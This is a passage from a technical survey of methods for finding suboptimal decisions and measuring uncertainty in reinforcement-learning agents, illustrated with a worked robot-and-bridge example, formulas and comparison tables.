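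Defining bugs by the value gap doesn't locate the bad decision. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. Every earlier state in the run is also a bug, including the one in which the car turned a corner 27 steps before. They therefore also define a fault, which is a decision that can take the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one. A state is safe if some policy can avoid failure whatever the random outcomes.

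The robot's only fault is going forward on the bridge. Turning right at the junction isn't a fault, because the robot could still turn back. Per-decision regret ranks the junction (2) above the bridge (1) because it also counts wasted steps. A developer would start with the junction to improve total reward, or with the bridge if they only care about falls.

Jain and colleagues tested neural policies on puzzles, truck-driving tasks and control problems such as Cart Pole. They searched backwards for faults through the states of runs that ended in failure. Their main search algorithm found at least one fault in 86% of these runs, and nearly always exactly one. In the other runs, the failure may have been unavoidable from the start, or the search may not have finished.

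They also tried searches that could depart from the agent's policy only once or twice per run. These confirmed far fewer bugs than the unlimited search. In the robot example, one change is enough to avoid the fall from the junction, but from the bridge it takes two, going back and then turning left. Some of the shortfall arises because they count each repeat of a corrected action as another change, so an agent that has to repeat one indefinitely exceeds any limit. Even so, the result suggests that tests of single changes miss many faults in practice.

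### Important states

Some well-known methods look for states that matter, which is a different property from being handled badly. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018 to pick short clips of an agent's play for people to watch, scores a state by the spread of its action values:

$$I(s)=\max_{a}Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_{a}Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Methods that look for "critical states" use similar scores, such as the best action's lead over the average one. The HIGHLIGHTS score is 3 at the junction and 2 on the bridge, so here it picks out the two states with faults. But the score measures how much a choice can matter, whichever choice the agent makes. For a perfect robot, which turns left at the junction and comes back from the bridge, the scores would still be 2 and 1.

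The agent's regret in a state can't exceed the spread of $Q^{*}$ there, which is the difference between the values of the best and worst actions. An analyst who knew $Q^{*}$ could therefore skip states with a small spread and check the agent's action in the others. The spread of the agent's own action values doesn't bound its regret in this way.

Another approach finds the moments in an episode that best predict its final reward. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) records many episodes and trains a second model to predict each episode's reward. A neural network encodes every time step, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have correlated outputs, captures similarities between steps and between whole episodes. A linear regression then predicts the reward, and its weights rank the time steps. The method needs only states, actions and rewards, so it works without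 access to the agent's network.

A prediction can only use what varies between episodes. The robot begins every episode by turning right at the junction, so the first step can't help to separate the episodes that earn 8 from those that end at −12, while the skid separates them perfectly. The method would probably rank the skid highest, although the robot has no useful choice there, and give no weight to the junction, where the robot's choice loses the most reward. If the recorded episodes included some random left turns, the junction would get some weight. Guo and colleagues do use the important steps to find and patch errors in policies, but to do so they have to try other actions in episodes the agent lost.

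### Exact values and the agent's own critic

An analyst with a complete model of the environment can calculate the loss exactly. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis* used a model checker to get the exact probability of a failure under the agent's policy, and model checkers can also compute the best possible values. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses a model checker to get each state's value and a ranking of its actions. It then checks a language model's explanations, such as a claim that an action is suboptimal, against these results.

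Several actions can be equally good, so comparing the agent with a single optimal plan can flag an optimal action as a mistake. If the plan used the left lane at $s_3$, a robot in the right lane would look mistaken. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) avoids this by listing all plans of optimal length and accepting the first action of any of them.

Without a model, the analyst needs estimates. The agent's own critic is the easiest source to use, but a poor one for finding suboptimal actions. An agent trained by Q-learning takes the action with the highest estimate, so an analyst who uses the same estimates to look for a better action will find none in any state, however bad the agent is.

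Suppose the robot's estimates start at 0 again, with a learning rate of 0.5, and it makes a single trip through the corridor early in training. The estimate for turning left moves to 0.5 × (−1 + 0 − 0) = −0.5, because the estimated value of continuing through the corridor is still 0. If the estimate for turning right later settles near its true value of 4, the robot stops turning left, and the −0.5 never changes. The critic then rates turning left about 4.5 lower than turning right, although turning left is actually better by 3.

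In actor-critic methods, the policy and the critic can disagree, and these disagreements may show where the agent acts suboptimally. But both networks learned from the same experience, so they are likely to make errors in the same unfamiliar states. Training a new critic on more varied data reduces this problem but requires collecting that data.

### Branching rollouts

A more reliable method is to try the other actions. The analyst puts the simulator in state $s$, takes action $a$, lets the agent continue as usual, and records the total reward. She repeats this many times for each action and compares the averages. This estimates the one-step advantage without relying on the critic.

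The difficulty is noise. Going forward on the bridge earns 9 with probability 0.8 and −11 with probability 0.2. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 20 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 8. Suppose the analyst has already corrected the junction, so that going back always earns 6. To detect the difference of 1, she has to estimate the value of going forward precisely enough. The standard error of an average over $n$ rollouts is $8/\sqrt{n}$, so for the difference to equal two standard errors she needs

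$$n=\Big(\frac{2\times 8}{1}\Big)^{2}=256$$

Even then she has only about a 50% chance of seeing a difference that large, because her estimate will fall short of the true difference half the time. To raise the chance to 80%, she needs a little over 500 rollouts. If both actions had returns this noisy, she would need twice as many for each action. At the junction, where the difference is 3, she needs only about 29 rollouts to reach two standard errors.

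The number of rollouts needed grows with the square of the noise and shrinks with the square of the loss, so small losses in random environments take many rollouts to find. Testing five actions in each of 1,000 states, with 256 rollouts per action, would require 1.28 million rollouts. At 0.3 seconds each, the speed Lin and colleagues reported for their humanoid tests, that would take more than four days.

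Using the same random draws in both branches can greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed. Suppose the robot either crosses at once or goes back first, and the simulator uses the same draw in both branches to decide whether it skids. Going back is then exactly 2 worse in every pair of rollouts, so one pair is enough. Sharing draws helps less when the branches lead to different situations, because they then have little randomness in common.

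Picking the highest of several noisy averages also makes losses appear where there are none. Suppose a state has five actions that are all worth the same. The highest of the five averages will exceed the true value by about 1.16 standard errors on average, so the agent's action will seem that much worse than the best one. If the returns have a standard deviation of 8 and the analyst uses 16 rollouts per action, the standard error is 2 and the apparent loss is about 2.3, larger than the real regret at the junction. With 256 rollouts it is still 0.58. With twenty equal actions, the excess rises to about 1.87 standard errors.

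The remedy is to choose the best action with one set of rollouts and measure its gain with a fresh set. When an analyst lists suspicious states, those at the top also need new rollouts before anyone tries to correct the agent's behavior there. If she examines 1,000 states where the agent makes no mistake and flags any where the alternative leads by two standard errors, she will flag about 23 by chance alone.

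More rollouts will not expose the fault at the bridge while the junction is uncorrected, because the one-step advantage at the bridge really is negative. The analyst has to change two decisions. Steinmetz and colleagues try every sequence of two actions, then let the agent continue from each resulting state. From the bridge, the sequence "back, left" puts the robot in the corridor for a total of −1 − 1 + 8 = 6, which exposes the fault. However, the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, and they stopped at two actions because their policies were slow to run.

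### Comparison with something better

The analyst can also run another policy, a planner or a human expert from the same state. If the alternative $\pi'$ earns more on average, the agent is suboptimal, and

$$V^{*}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\;\geq\;V^{\pi'}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

The difference is a lower bound on the agent's loss because the best possible behaviour may do better than the alternative. For example, a robot that turned left at the junction but then wasted a step in the corridor would earn 6. From this, the analyst could conclude only that the agent loses at least 2, when the real loss is 3. If the alternative does no better than the agent, the analyst learns nothing about the agent's loss.

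Planning researchers have many ways to calculate optimistic estimates, which never fall below the best possible reward. Steinmetz and colleagues found that these estimates can't replace a better alternative as evidence that an agent acts suboptimally, even when the analyst compares one state with another. For example, an estimate that ignores skidding gives the bridge a value of 9, but the robot's 5 could still be the best possible. Optimistic estimates can, however, show that an agent acts optimally from a state. The corridor is two steps from the goal, so no agent can earn more than 8 from there, and the robot earns 8.

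Their experiments used neural policies for ten standard planning problems without randomness. Since they couldn't calculate the best plan in most cases, they counted the states where a search found a better plan than the agent's. In Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, the policy solved all 35 problem instances, but Aras, a program that shortens existing plans, found a better plan from 90% of the tested states. The success rate alone would not have revealed this problem.

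No single search was best everywhere. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, the two-action search confirmed bugs in 49% of the states the policy solved, and Aras in 20%. In a transport problem, the two-action search confirmed bugs in 37% and Aras in 49%. These percentages are minimums, because a better plan may exist even where neither search found one.

Policies saved during training are convenient alternatives to compare with the final policy. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) make this comparison in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*. They also switch between the saved policies within a run, so a policy that never reaches the goal can still contribute a useful sequence of actions. If one early version of the robot went back from the bridge and another turned left at the junction, the combination would earn 6 from the bridge, which might be more than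 either version earns alone. Sievers and colleagues report that their method is competitive with the best earlier ones and that combining it with them works even better. *On Picking Good Policies* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) uses action-policy tests to choose between trained policies.

An analyst who has only the finished agent can look for where it acts suboptimally by training a second agent to outperform it. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) first run two hours of failure tests on the agent and record everything it does. They train a "challenger" on this record by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data without new interaction. They then spend two hours searching for starting states where the challenger gets more reward than the agent. Across five control tasks, searches with their best challengers found about 2,518 such states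 per task on average, roughly 50% more than the methods they compared with.

The challenger need not be better overall. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-link pendulum up to a target height, the challengers did slightly worse than the agent on average (−84.2 against −81.3) but still beat it from 5,450 starting states. These counts overstate the number of separate problems. In Mountain Car, 3,752 states fell into only 58 cells of the grid that He and colleagues used to count distinct bugs. A state also counted if the challenger earned any more reward than the agent, even by reaching the hilltop just one step sooner.

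He and colleagues assume that neither the agent nor the environment behaves randomly, so comparing one run of each agent is fair. With randomness, the method can report bugs in a perfect agent. Suppose the robot under test is perfect and always earns 7 from the junction, while the challenger is the robot that crosses the bridge, which earns 8 in four runs out of five. The method would count each run that earns 8 as a bug in the perfect robot.

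A challenger's failure to outperform the agent doesn't show that the agent is near-optimal, although He and colleagues claim it does. In this section's robot example, the recorded data contain no left turns at the junction, and BCQ, the offline algorithm that worked best for them, keeps the challenger close to actions in the data. The challenger would almost certainly turn right too, and both would average 4 when 7 was available.

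Because a planner doesn't rely on the agent's policy, it can find solutions the agent misses. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) uses a search that tries action sequences up to a maximum length, guided by a rough estimate of the distance to the goal. The search doesn't need the environment's rules, only a way to see where a sequence ends. If it finds a route where the agent failed, the agent could have done better. But in a random environment, a sequence that worked once may have been lucky, so the analyst has to rerun it before relying on it.

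### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic tests compare an agent only with itself, so they don't require the optimal value or a second policy. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros et al., 2022) introduced them to action-policy testing. If an agent solves a task but fails an easier version of it, the failure was avoidable, because what worked on the harder version would also have worked on the easier one.

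Gross and colleagues applied this test to Cart Pole with their tool Gimitest. They reduced the pole's angle from the vertical to make each starting state easier, and found over 100 cases where the agent balanced the pole from the harder state but dropped it from the easier one. The test relies on the assumption that one state is easier, but a smaller angle doesn't always make the task easier. A pole that leans left while swinging to the right may be easier to catch than an upright pole with the same swing.

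Someone has to write such relations for each environment. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) generates them automatically for planning problems. One of its methods transforms a state into another that is suitable for comparison. Another keeps the best known result from each state it has met and compares them. For example, if an earlier run earned 7 from the junction, the bridge must be worth at least −1 + 7 = 6, so a robot that earns 5 there is suboptimal. These tests found bugs much faster than searching for better plans.

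The same idea can reveal inefficiency in successful runs. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang et al., 2025) tested four navigation models that look for objects in simulated homes. The models had learned by imitating shortest paths, not from rewards. Each test runs the original task and then a version with a change that shouldn't make an optimal agent's route shorter. If the changed run takes fewer steps, the original route was too long. In one case, an agent took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when it also had to visit an intermediate goal.

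Wu and colleagues used four relations, with 200 original tasks and 200 changed ones for each relation and model:

| Relation | Change to the task | Average share of tests with a shorter run |
|---|---|---|
| Position | the agent first heads for another object, for a quarter of the original run's steps | 33.6% |
| Action | a different action replaces the one halfway through | 20.3% |
| Condition | the camera has a narrower field of view | 36.9% |
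| Scene | the room has different materials or lighting | 37.0% |

The overall average was 31.9%, compared with 27.3% for the best of six other methods. That method also changed the tasks, for example with geometric transformations. Checking whether the agent revisited the same place found only 5.1%, and randomly altering the network's weights to look for shorter routes found 2 to 3%. Wu and colleagues also picked the changes that differed most from the original task, which raised the detection rate by about 4 percentage points. Many of the losses were large. When the model with a built-in object detector had to find nearby targets, for example, the position test shortened its route by more than 20% in 46% of cases.

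These numbers show that shorter routes existed, but not that the agent chose badly with the information it had. Even an ideal agent will sometimes open the wrong door first if it doesn't know where the toilet is. If a change of lighting merely made the agent search the rooms in a different order, the new route would be shorter about half the time. Repeating the unchanged task and averaging over many homes would help distinguish a poor search strategy from bad luck.

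The method would also miss the robot's fault. A successful crossing takes two steps and the route through the corridor takes three, so sending the robot to the corridor first doesn't shorten its run. Wu and colleagues compare the number of steps only when both runs succeed, so the method ignores runs that end in a fall. They acknowledge that counting steps leaves out other things that matter, such as energy or safety.

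### What "suboptimal" assumes

Every measure in this section assumes that the reward function captures what people want. The robot's right turn is a mistake because of the particular numbers in its reward. If the reward for each step were −5 instead of −1, the corridor would be worth 10 − 15 = −5 from the junction, and the bridge would be worth −4.8. The same robot would then be optimal in every state, with no value gap, but it would still fall one time in five.

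He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They test the agent against the reward it was trained on and treat the design of that reward as a separate problem, though a developer can add a new concern to the reward and rerun the tests. Steinmetz and colleagues allow the testing objective to differ from the training objective. For example, a driving agent may have learned to balance safety against travel time, but a tester can still count every avoidable crash as a bug. If falls are the only concern, the robot's use of the bridge is a fault whatever the penalty per step.

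A separate objective reveals only problems that someone has anticipated. If the agent has learned to exploit a mistake in its reward, and no test objective covers the harm, the agent can have a value gap of zero everywhere. An analyst would then have to find the problem by looking at what the agent does and where it goes.

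## Finding where the agent is uncertain

An analyst needs a better policy or a great many rollouts to measure how much reward an agent loses. Uncertainty is often easier to measure, because she can read some forms of it directly from the agent's networks. It is also useful to an operator, who can't calculate regret while the robot is driving but could step in when its uncertainty is high. However, researchers use "uncertainty" for at least four quantities, which are often high in different states.

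| Quantity | Measure | What the analyst needs | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecision between actions | policy entropy, or the lead of the top action over the next | the policy's action probabilities | flags harmless ties and misses firm mistakes |
| Disagreement among critics (epistemic) | standard deviation of several critics' estimates | several critics trained separately | misses errors that all the critics share |
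| Spread of returns (aleatoric) | standard deviation of the total reward | many rollouts, or a critic that predicts a whole distribution | is high for good and bad gambles alike |
| Unfamiliarity of the state | visit counts, novelty scores | the training log | flags places the agent is right to avoid |

### Indecision between actions

Policy entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions:

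$$H(s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log_2 \pi(a\mid s)$$

The robot always takes its most probable action, so the exact probabilities haven't mattered until now. Suppose its network gives each lane at $s_3$ a probability of 0.5 and gives the right turn at the junction 0.98. The entropy is 1 bit at $s_3$, the most that two actions allow, and 0.14 bits at the junction. But both lanes are optimal, and the right turn is a mistake. If an operator told the robot to stop and ask for help whenever its entropy exceeded 0.5 bits, it would ask at $s_3$, where either lane is fine, and make the wrong turn at the junction without asking.

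A repaired robot that turned left with probability 0.98 would also have an entropy of 0.14 bits there. Entropy depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which action is most likely.

The margin is the difference between the two highest action probabilities, so a smaller margin means more uncertainty. It is 0 at the lanes and 0.96 at the junction, which ranks the two states the same way as entropy. With more than two actions, the two measures can rank states differently. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 give an entropy of 1 bit and a margin of 0, while 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give a higher entropy of 1.92 bits but also a larger margin of 0.2.

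Q-learning agents have no action probabilities. The analyst can convert their action values into probabilities with a softmax, but she has to choose its temperature, which controls how strongly a difference in value affects the probabilities. If the robot's estimates at the junction are −0.5 for left and 4 for right, the same agent has an entropy of 0.09 bits at a temperature of 1 and 0.87 bits at a temperature of 5.

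Harmless indecision is common in practice. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) measured the confidence of an agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on a scale from −1 to 1. The agent averaged −0.8 although it hopped very well. Its confidence in moving the foot joint rose as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where the foot has little effect. The training algorithm also rewards the agent for keeping its actions random, which probably lowered the score further.

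STACHE's robustness region is the connected set of states that share a decision. Its size shows how easily the decision changes, and measuring it doesn't require probabilities. Two states are neighbours if they differ by one in a single numeric variable, or differ in a single categorical variable. Elashkin and Grumberg found that a small region can be a sign of precision as well as uncertainty. They examined a simulated taxi standing next to its passenger at three stages of training. The untrained network drove into a wall, and its region had 9 states. The half-trained and fully trained networks both picked the passenger up, and their regions had only 3 states, which differed only in the destination. The destination doesn't affect the decision to pick up the passenger, but picking up would be wrong if the taxi or the passenger were anywhere else, so the region ought to be small.

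For a navigation decision, the region instead grew with training, from 1 state when the half-trained network drove the wrong way to 125 when the fully trained one drove the right way. The right size therefore depends on the action. Elashkin and Grumberg also found an agent on a small grid whose decision to move forward had a region of 2 states, compared with 16 for a similar decision elsewhere, and they call the first decision brittle. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they don't report how much reward the agent loses there. If turning one step earlier loses no reward, the agent is only choosing between two equally good routes.

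### Disagreement among critics

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of experience. To estimate it, the analyst trains $K$ critics, known together as an ensemble, from different random starting weights or on different samples of the data. She then measures how far apart their estimates are:

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(Q_k(s,a)-\bar Q(s,a)\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the average estimate. Suppose five critics estimate the value of turning left at the junction as 2, 9, 6, 12 and 1, and the value of turning right as 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. The standard deviation is 4.1 for left and 0.14 for right. The robot has turned right thousands of times and hardly ever left, so the critics' estimates are close together for the right turn and little better than guesses for the left.

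The average estimate is 6 for left and 4 for right, so a robot that followed the average would turn left. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for training agents on stored data, is more cautious and subtracts a multiple $\kappa$ of the spread from the average. With $\kappa=1$, left scores 6 − 4.1 = 1.9 and right about 3.9, so the robot turns right, as it would with any $\kappa$ above about 0.5. Such caution is sensible when a bad guess could break the robot, but it also keeps the robot from finding out that left is better.

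The disagreement is a good reason for the analyst to test the left turn. The corridor route is deterministic, so a single rollout would give the answer, 7.

With only five critics, the spread is a rough estimate. If the critics' values are normally distributed, this spread is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 2.8 to 13. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, also warns about this problem in small ensembles.

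An analyst can also train several models of the environment and measure how much their predictions of the next state differ. This shows where the agent's surroundings are unfamiliar, even if the reward there is easy to predict. The method needs no critic, but the predictions can also differ on details that don't affect the reward, such as the colour of a corridor.

### Spread of returns

Going forward on the bridge earns 9 or −11, with a standard deviation of 8. More training won't reduce this aleatoric uncertainty. The analyst can estimate it by running many rollouts or by training a distributional critic, which predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of their average.

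She can't tell from a large spread which step is random. The return from turning right at the junction is either 8 or −12 and also has a standard deviation of 8, even though the turn always leads to the bridge. Once the robot is skidding, the spread is zero because a fall is certain. Sorting states from largest to smallest spread would therefore put skidding, the worst state in the environment, at the bottom.

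You also can't tell from the spread whether a gamble is a good one. If the penalty for each step were 5 instead of 1, crossing the bridge would be the best choice, but the standard deviation would still be 8.

An ensemble of distributional critics can estimate both kinds of uncertainty at once. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) gives a formula for this, first formalised by Clements and colleagues in 2020. Each critic $\psi$ predicts a set of quantiles $\theta_\tau$, which are returns that divide the distribution into equally likely parts, and the total variance splits in two:

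$$\underbrace{\mathbb{V}_{\tau,\psi}[\theta_\tau]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\mathbb{V}_{\psi}(\theta_\tau)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{V}_{\tau}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\psi}(\theta_\tau)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Five quantiles are enough to describe the returns on the bridge: −11, 9, 9, 9 and 9. If two critics both predict these, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 64, a standard deviation of 8. Suppose instead that one critic was trained without any skids and predicts 9 for all five. The critics' lowest quantiles, −11 and 9, have a variance of 100, and the other four pairs have a variance of 0, so the epistemic part is the average, 20. The averaged quantiles are −1, 9, 9, 9 and 9, so the aleatoric part falls to 16. The formula correctly shows that the critics need more data, but it also halves the estimated standard deviation of returns,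 from 8 to 4. An analyst shouldn't trust the aleatoric estimate until the epistemic one is small.

Ordinary critics can fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose each critic learns from separate runs with a learning rate of 0.5, so that every crossing moves its estimate halfway towards the latest outcome. The estimates on the bridge never settle, and the standard deviation between critics stays near $8\sqrt{0.5/1.5}\approx 4.6$. This is more than the 4.1 for the untried left turn, even though the robot has crossed the bridge thousands of times. A learning rate of 0.01 would reduce the deviation on the bridge to about 0.6. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) treats the variance of its critics as epistemic, but acknowledges that variance alone can't separate noise in the environment from a real change in conditions.

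### Unfamiliar states

The simplest sign of inexperience is a low visit count. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) record how often the agent visits each state, $n(s)$, and how often it takes each action there, $n(s,a)$. They list the states with the lowest counts or with counts below a threshold.

A state can be rare for several reasons. The agent may not have explored it enough, the environment may seldom produce it, or the agent may have learned to avoid it because something bad happened there. In the robot's 1,000 rollouts, the corridor has a count of 0 and the skid about 200. The robot needs to explore the corridor more, but it should not seek out skids.

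The robot starts at the junction every time, so state counts don't reveal the problem there. An analyst should count actions as well as states, because the count for the left turn does reveal it.

Counting how often each state occurs fails when states are images or continuous measurements, because almost every state occurs only once. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest using a model that recognises familiar inputs instead. A common choice is an autoencoder trained on the states in the training log, with its reconstruction error used as a novelty score. The score depends on how hard the state is to reconstruct, so a familiar state with a lot of visual detail can score as more novel than an unfamiliar but plain one.

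### Sure or unsure, right or wrong

An agent can be sure or unsure of an action, and in either case the action can be right or wrong. On the bridge, for example, the robot is unsure if its network gives going forward a probability of 0.55 and going back 0.45.

| | The action is optimal | The action is suboptimal |
|---|---|---|
| **Sure** | Junction after a repair, left 0.98. Leave it alone, apart from routine checks. | Junction now, right 0.98. Test the other action, add experience of it and retrain. |
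| **Unsure** | Lanes, 0.5 each. Do nothing if the actions are equally good; otherwise train more. | Bridge, forward 0.55. Ask the operator for help now and train more later. |

Confident mistakes are the most dangerous, because a robot that asks for help only when it is unsure will not ask for help with them. The analyst has to look for them with the tests of suboptimality described earlier. She can start where the critics disagree, as they do at the junction, where the policy is nearly certain but the critics' value estimates for the alternative action differ widely.

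Agents can become sure of a mistake while their rewards are still rising. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained agents to attack company networks in Microsoft's simulator CyberBattleSim. One attacker trained on a network of 500 machines using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. For the first 18 episodes, its entropy was high and its reward generally improved. Between episodes 19 and 25, the entropy fell almost to zero and the gap between the scores of its top two actions jumped. The reward was still improving then and deteriorated only later. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the attacker always preferred the same action, connecting to a Git service.

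A developer who watched only the reward would have noticed the problem several episodes late. Goel and colleagues conclude that the collapse in entropy caused the later failure, but their evidence is only that the collapse came first, in one algorithm on one network. Entropy also falls when training goes well, and elsewhere in the paper they interpret a similar sharpening of preferences between episodes 10 and 25 as a sign that an agent is converging on a good strategy. A sudden fall in entropy is therefore a reason to check whether the agent has stopped trying better actions, but the fall alone doesn't show that it has.

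Goel and colleagues also studied how another attacker, trained by deep Q-learning, coped with rule-based defences that changed during training. They tracked the temporal-difference error, the gap between the critic's estimate and the estimate implied by the next step. When a defence blocked the attacker's favourite action, this error rose about sevenfold but soon fell back, and the reward barely changed. When a defence kept resetting captured machines at random, the error stayed high, and they attribute this to learning that could not settle.

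Random resets would keep the error high even for a perfect critic. On the robot's bridge, where the correct value is 5, each safe crossing gives an error of 9 − 5 = +4 and each skid gives −1 − 10 − 5 = −16. These errors average to zero, but their average absolute value is 6.4, and training cannot reduce it. Part of the error in the reset experiment may therefore come from chance in the environment rather than poor learning.

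Confusing the two can make training worse. Prioritised experience replay trains the agent more often on transitions with large errors, on the assumption that it has most to learn from them. A robot trained this way would keep replaying its skids long after it had learned how much they reduce its reward. In the two largest networks that Goel and colleagues tried, prioritised replay gave the Q-learning attacker a lower reward than ordinary replay. They attribute this to transitions with large errors but little information.

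### Calibration

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if the errors are as large as it predicts. For example, if a critic's errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of the true values should lie within two predicted standard deviations of the critic's estimates. A weaker requirement is that the uncertainty estimate ranks states correctly, so that states with higher estimated uncertainty have larger errors. Ranking is enough for an analyst to choose which states to test next, but setting a threshold for an operator to step in, or giving an auditor a margin of error, requires calibration.

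The analyst can check both by running rollouts from a sample of states and comparing the average return with the critics' average estimate. She needs enough rollouts to keep sampling noise from looking like critic error. With sixteen rollouts from the bridge, the average return has a standard error of 2, so even a perfect critic would appear to be wrong by about 1.6.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that ensembles consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods, the main alternative, at calibration and at detecting unfamiliar inputs, although their advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. *UNIQ* describes an ensemble's spread as low on familiar data and high on unfamiliar data, which is what the analyst wants. But the size of the spread varies from task to task, so *UNIQ* rescales it.

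Most of this evidence comes from supervised learning, where a network learns from correct answers. A critic learns partly from its own estimates of later states, which makes the problem harder. If the critics' estimates are uncertain in the corridor, they should also be uncertain at the left turn that leads to it, so a method has to pass uncertainty back to earlier states along with the values. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) finds that existing methods are brittle across environments. They can fail at estimating uncertainty, passing it back, or using it to choose actions. The paper tests whether the estimates pick out unfamiliar states and correlate with the critic's actual errors on a task in which the agent swings up a pole on a cart. It reports that calibration depends on the prior, the part of each network that determines its predictions before any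 training.

Ensembles can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose all five of the robot's critics start at 0 and learn from the same log, which contains a single trip through the corridor. Like the critic in the earlier example, each values the left turn at −0.5. Their disagreement is zero, but every critic is wrong by 7.5.

Starting the critics from different random values avoids this, but then the spread depends on those values. If the log contained no left turns, the critics would disagree about the left turn as much as they did before training. Drawing their starting values from a range ten times as wide would make that disagreement ten times as large, even with the same data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a similar result for linear models with more parameters than data points, where the disagreement is noise left over from the starting weights. In these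 models, the spread is still zero wherever the data determine the answer and usually positive elsewhere, so it can separate known from unknown inputs even though its size is arbitrary. The paper also proves that in another setting, where training leads every network to the same answer, disagreement falls to zero although real uncertainty remains. Practical ensembles lie between these two extremes.

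Experiments with large networks show the same weakness. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks for data arranged as connected points, such as road sensors. The ensemble members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, so they still agreed on unfamiliar inputs as their errors grew. In those conditions, the ensemble scored less than 3% better than a single network on a standard measure of probabilistic predictions.

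*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), which tested five versions of one world model, has the result closest to the analyst's problem. Disagreement between the versions had a correlation of 0.678 with their error when the actions came from the policy for the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. In a follow-up test, the relation weakened as the starting situation became less familiar and also as the actions became less familiar.

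This is a problem for the methods of choosing states described earlier. Random starts, generated states and searches for failures are useful because they reach states off the agent's usual path, but disagreement seems to be least reliable in those states. A partial remedy in the same study was to combine disagreement with a score for how close a situation is to the training data. With equal weights, the combination ranked errors better than disagreement alone. An analyst could similarly combine critic disagreement with visit counts.

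Rescaling can correct the size of the estimates. *CLEAR* (2025), a method for supervised learning, multiplies the spread of its ensemble by a factor chosen so that the intended share of held-out answers falls within the predicted range. If the held-out data come from the agent's own rollouts, the factor will be right for the junction and the bridge but may be wrong for the corridor. Rescaling also can't correct a spread of zero, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

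The agent may also have reached the states where the estimates are least accurate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training a policy on a learned model of the environment favors actions with high predicted reward, which leads the policy to states where the model is too optimistic. Errors in those states will be larger than in a random sample, so a calibration check on random states will miss them.

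### Interestingness analysis

Since each measure has blind spots, an analyst may want to use several together. Sequeira and Gervasio have developed this approach since 2019 under the name "interestingness analysis". It picks out moments that might prompt a person to examine the agent more closely.

The early version, which they set out in full in 2020, has four analyses and was for agents with a small number of discrete states. Frequency uses the visit counts described above. Execution certainty is the entropy of the agent's past choices, divided by the maximum possible entropy. If the robot turned left on 5% of its visits to the junction during training, its normalised entropy would be 0.29, compared with 0.14 for the final policy. This measure can therefore reveal decisions that were hard to learn.

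Transition value compares each state with the states that can follow it. It lists low points, which have a lower value than all of their possible next states, and high points, which have a higher value than all of them. If finished episodes have a value of 0, the junction and the skid are low points, while the bridge is a high point because everything after it is worth less than 5. The agent can therefore be making a mistake in a "favourable" situation. Sequence analysis finds the most likely path from a low point to a high point.

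*IXDRL* extends the approach to neural networks and a wider range of training algorithms. It scores the agent at every step on up to seven dimensions, nearly all on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores use only what has happened so far, so an operator could follow them live. An agent that controls several things at once, such as Hopper's joints, gets a separate confidence score for each. The robot's scores below use its true values and the change in value over one step, whereas Sequeira and Gervasio use the last few steps.

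| Dimension | Calculation | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Value | the critic's value, rescaled so that the lowest in all runs is −1 and the highest is 1 | skid −1, junction 0.87, bridge 1 |
| Confidence | $1-2J$, where $J$ is the entropy divided by its maximum | junction 0.72, lanes −1 |
| Goal conduciveness | $\sin(\arctan(100\,\Delta V))$, where $\Delta V$ is the change in value on a scale from 0 to 1 | reaching the bridge 0.99, skidding −1 |
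| Incongruity | the temporal-difference error divided by the range of rewards | safe crossing 0.21, skidding −0.84 |
| Riskiness | the best action value minus the worst or, for agents with only a policy, $2(p_1-p_2)-1$ for the two highest probabilities | junction 3, or 0.92 |
| Stochasticity | how close the predicted returns come to an even spread over the critic's range | forward on the bridge 0.6 |
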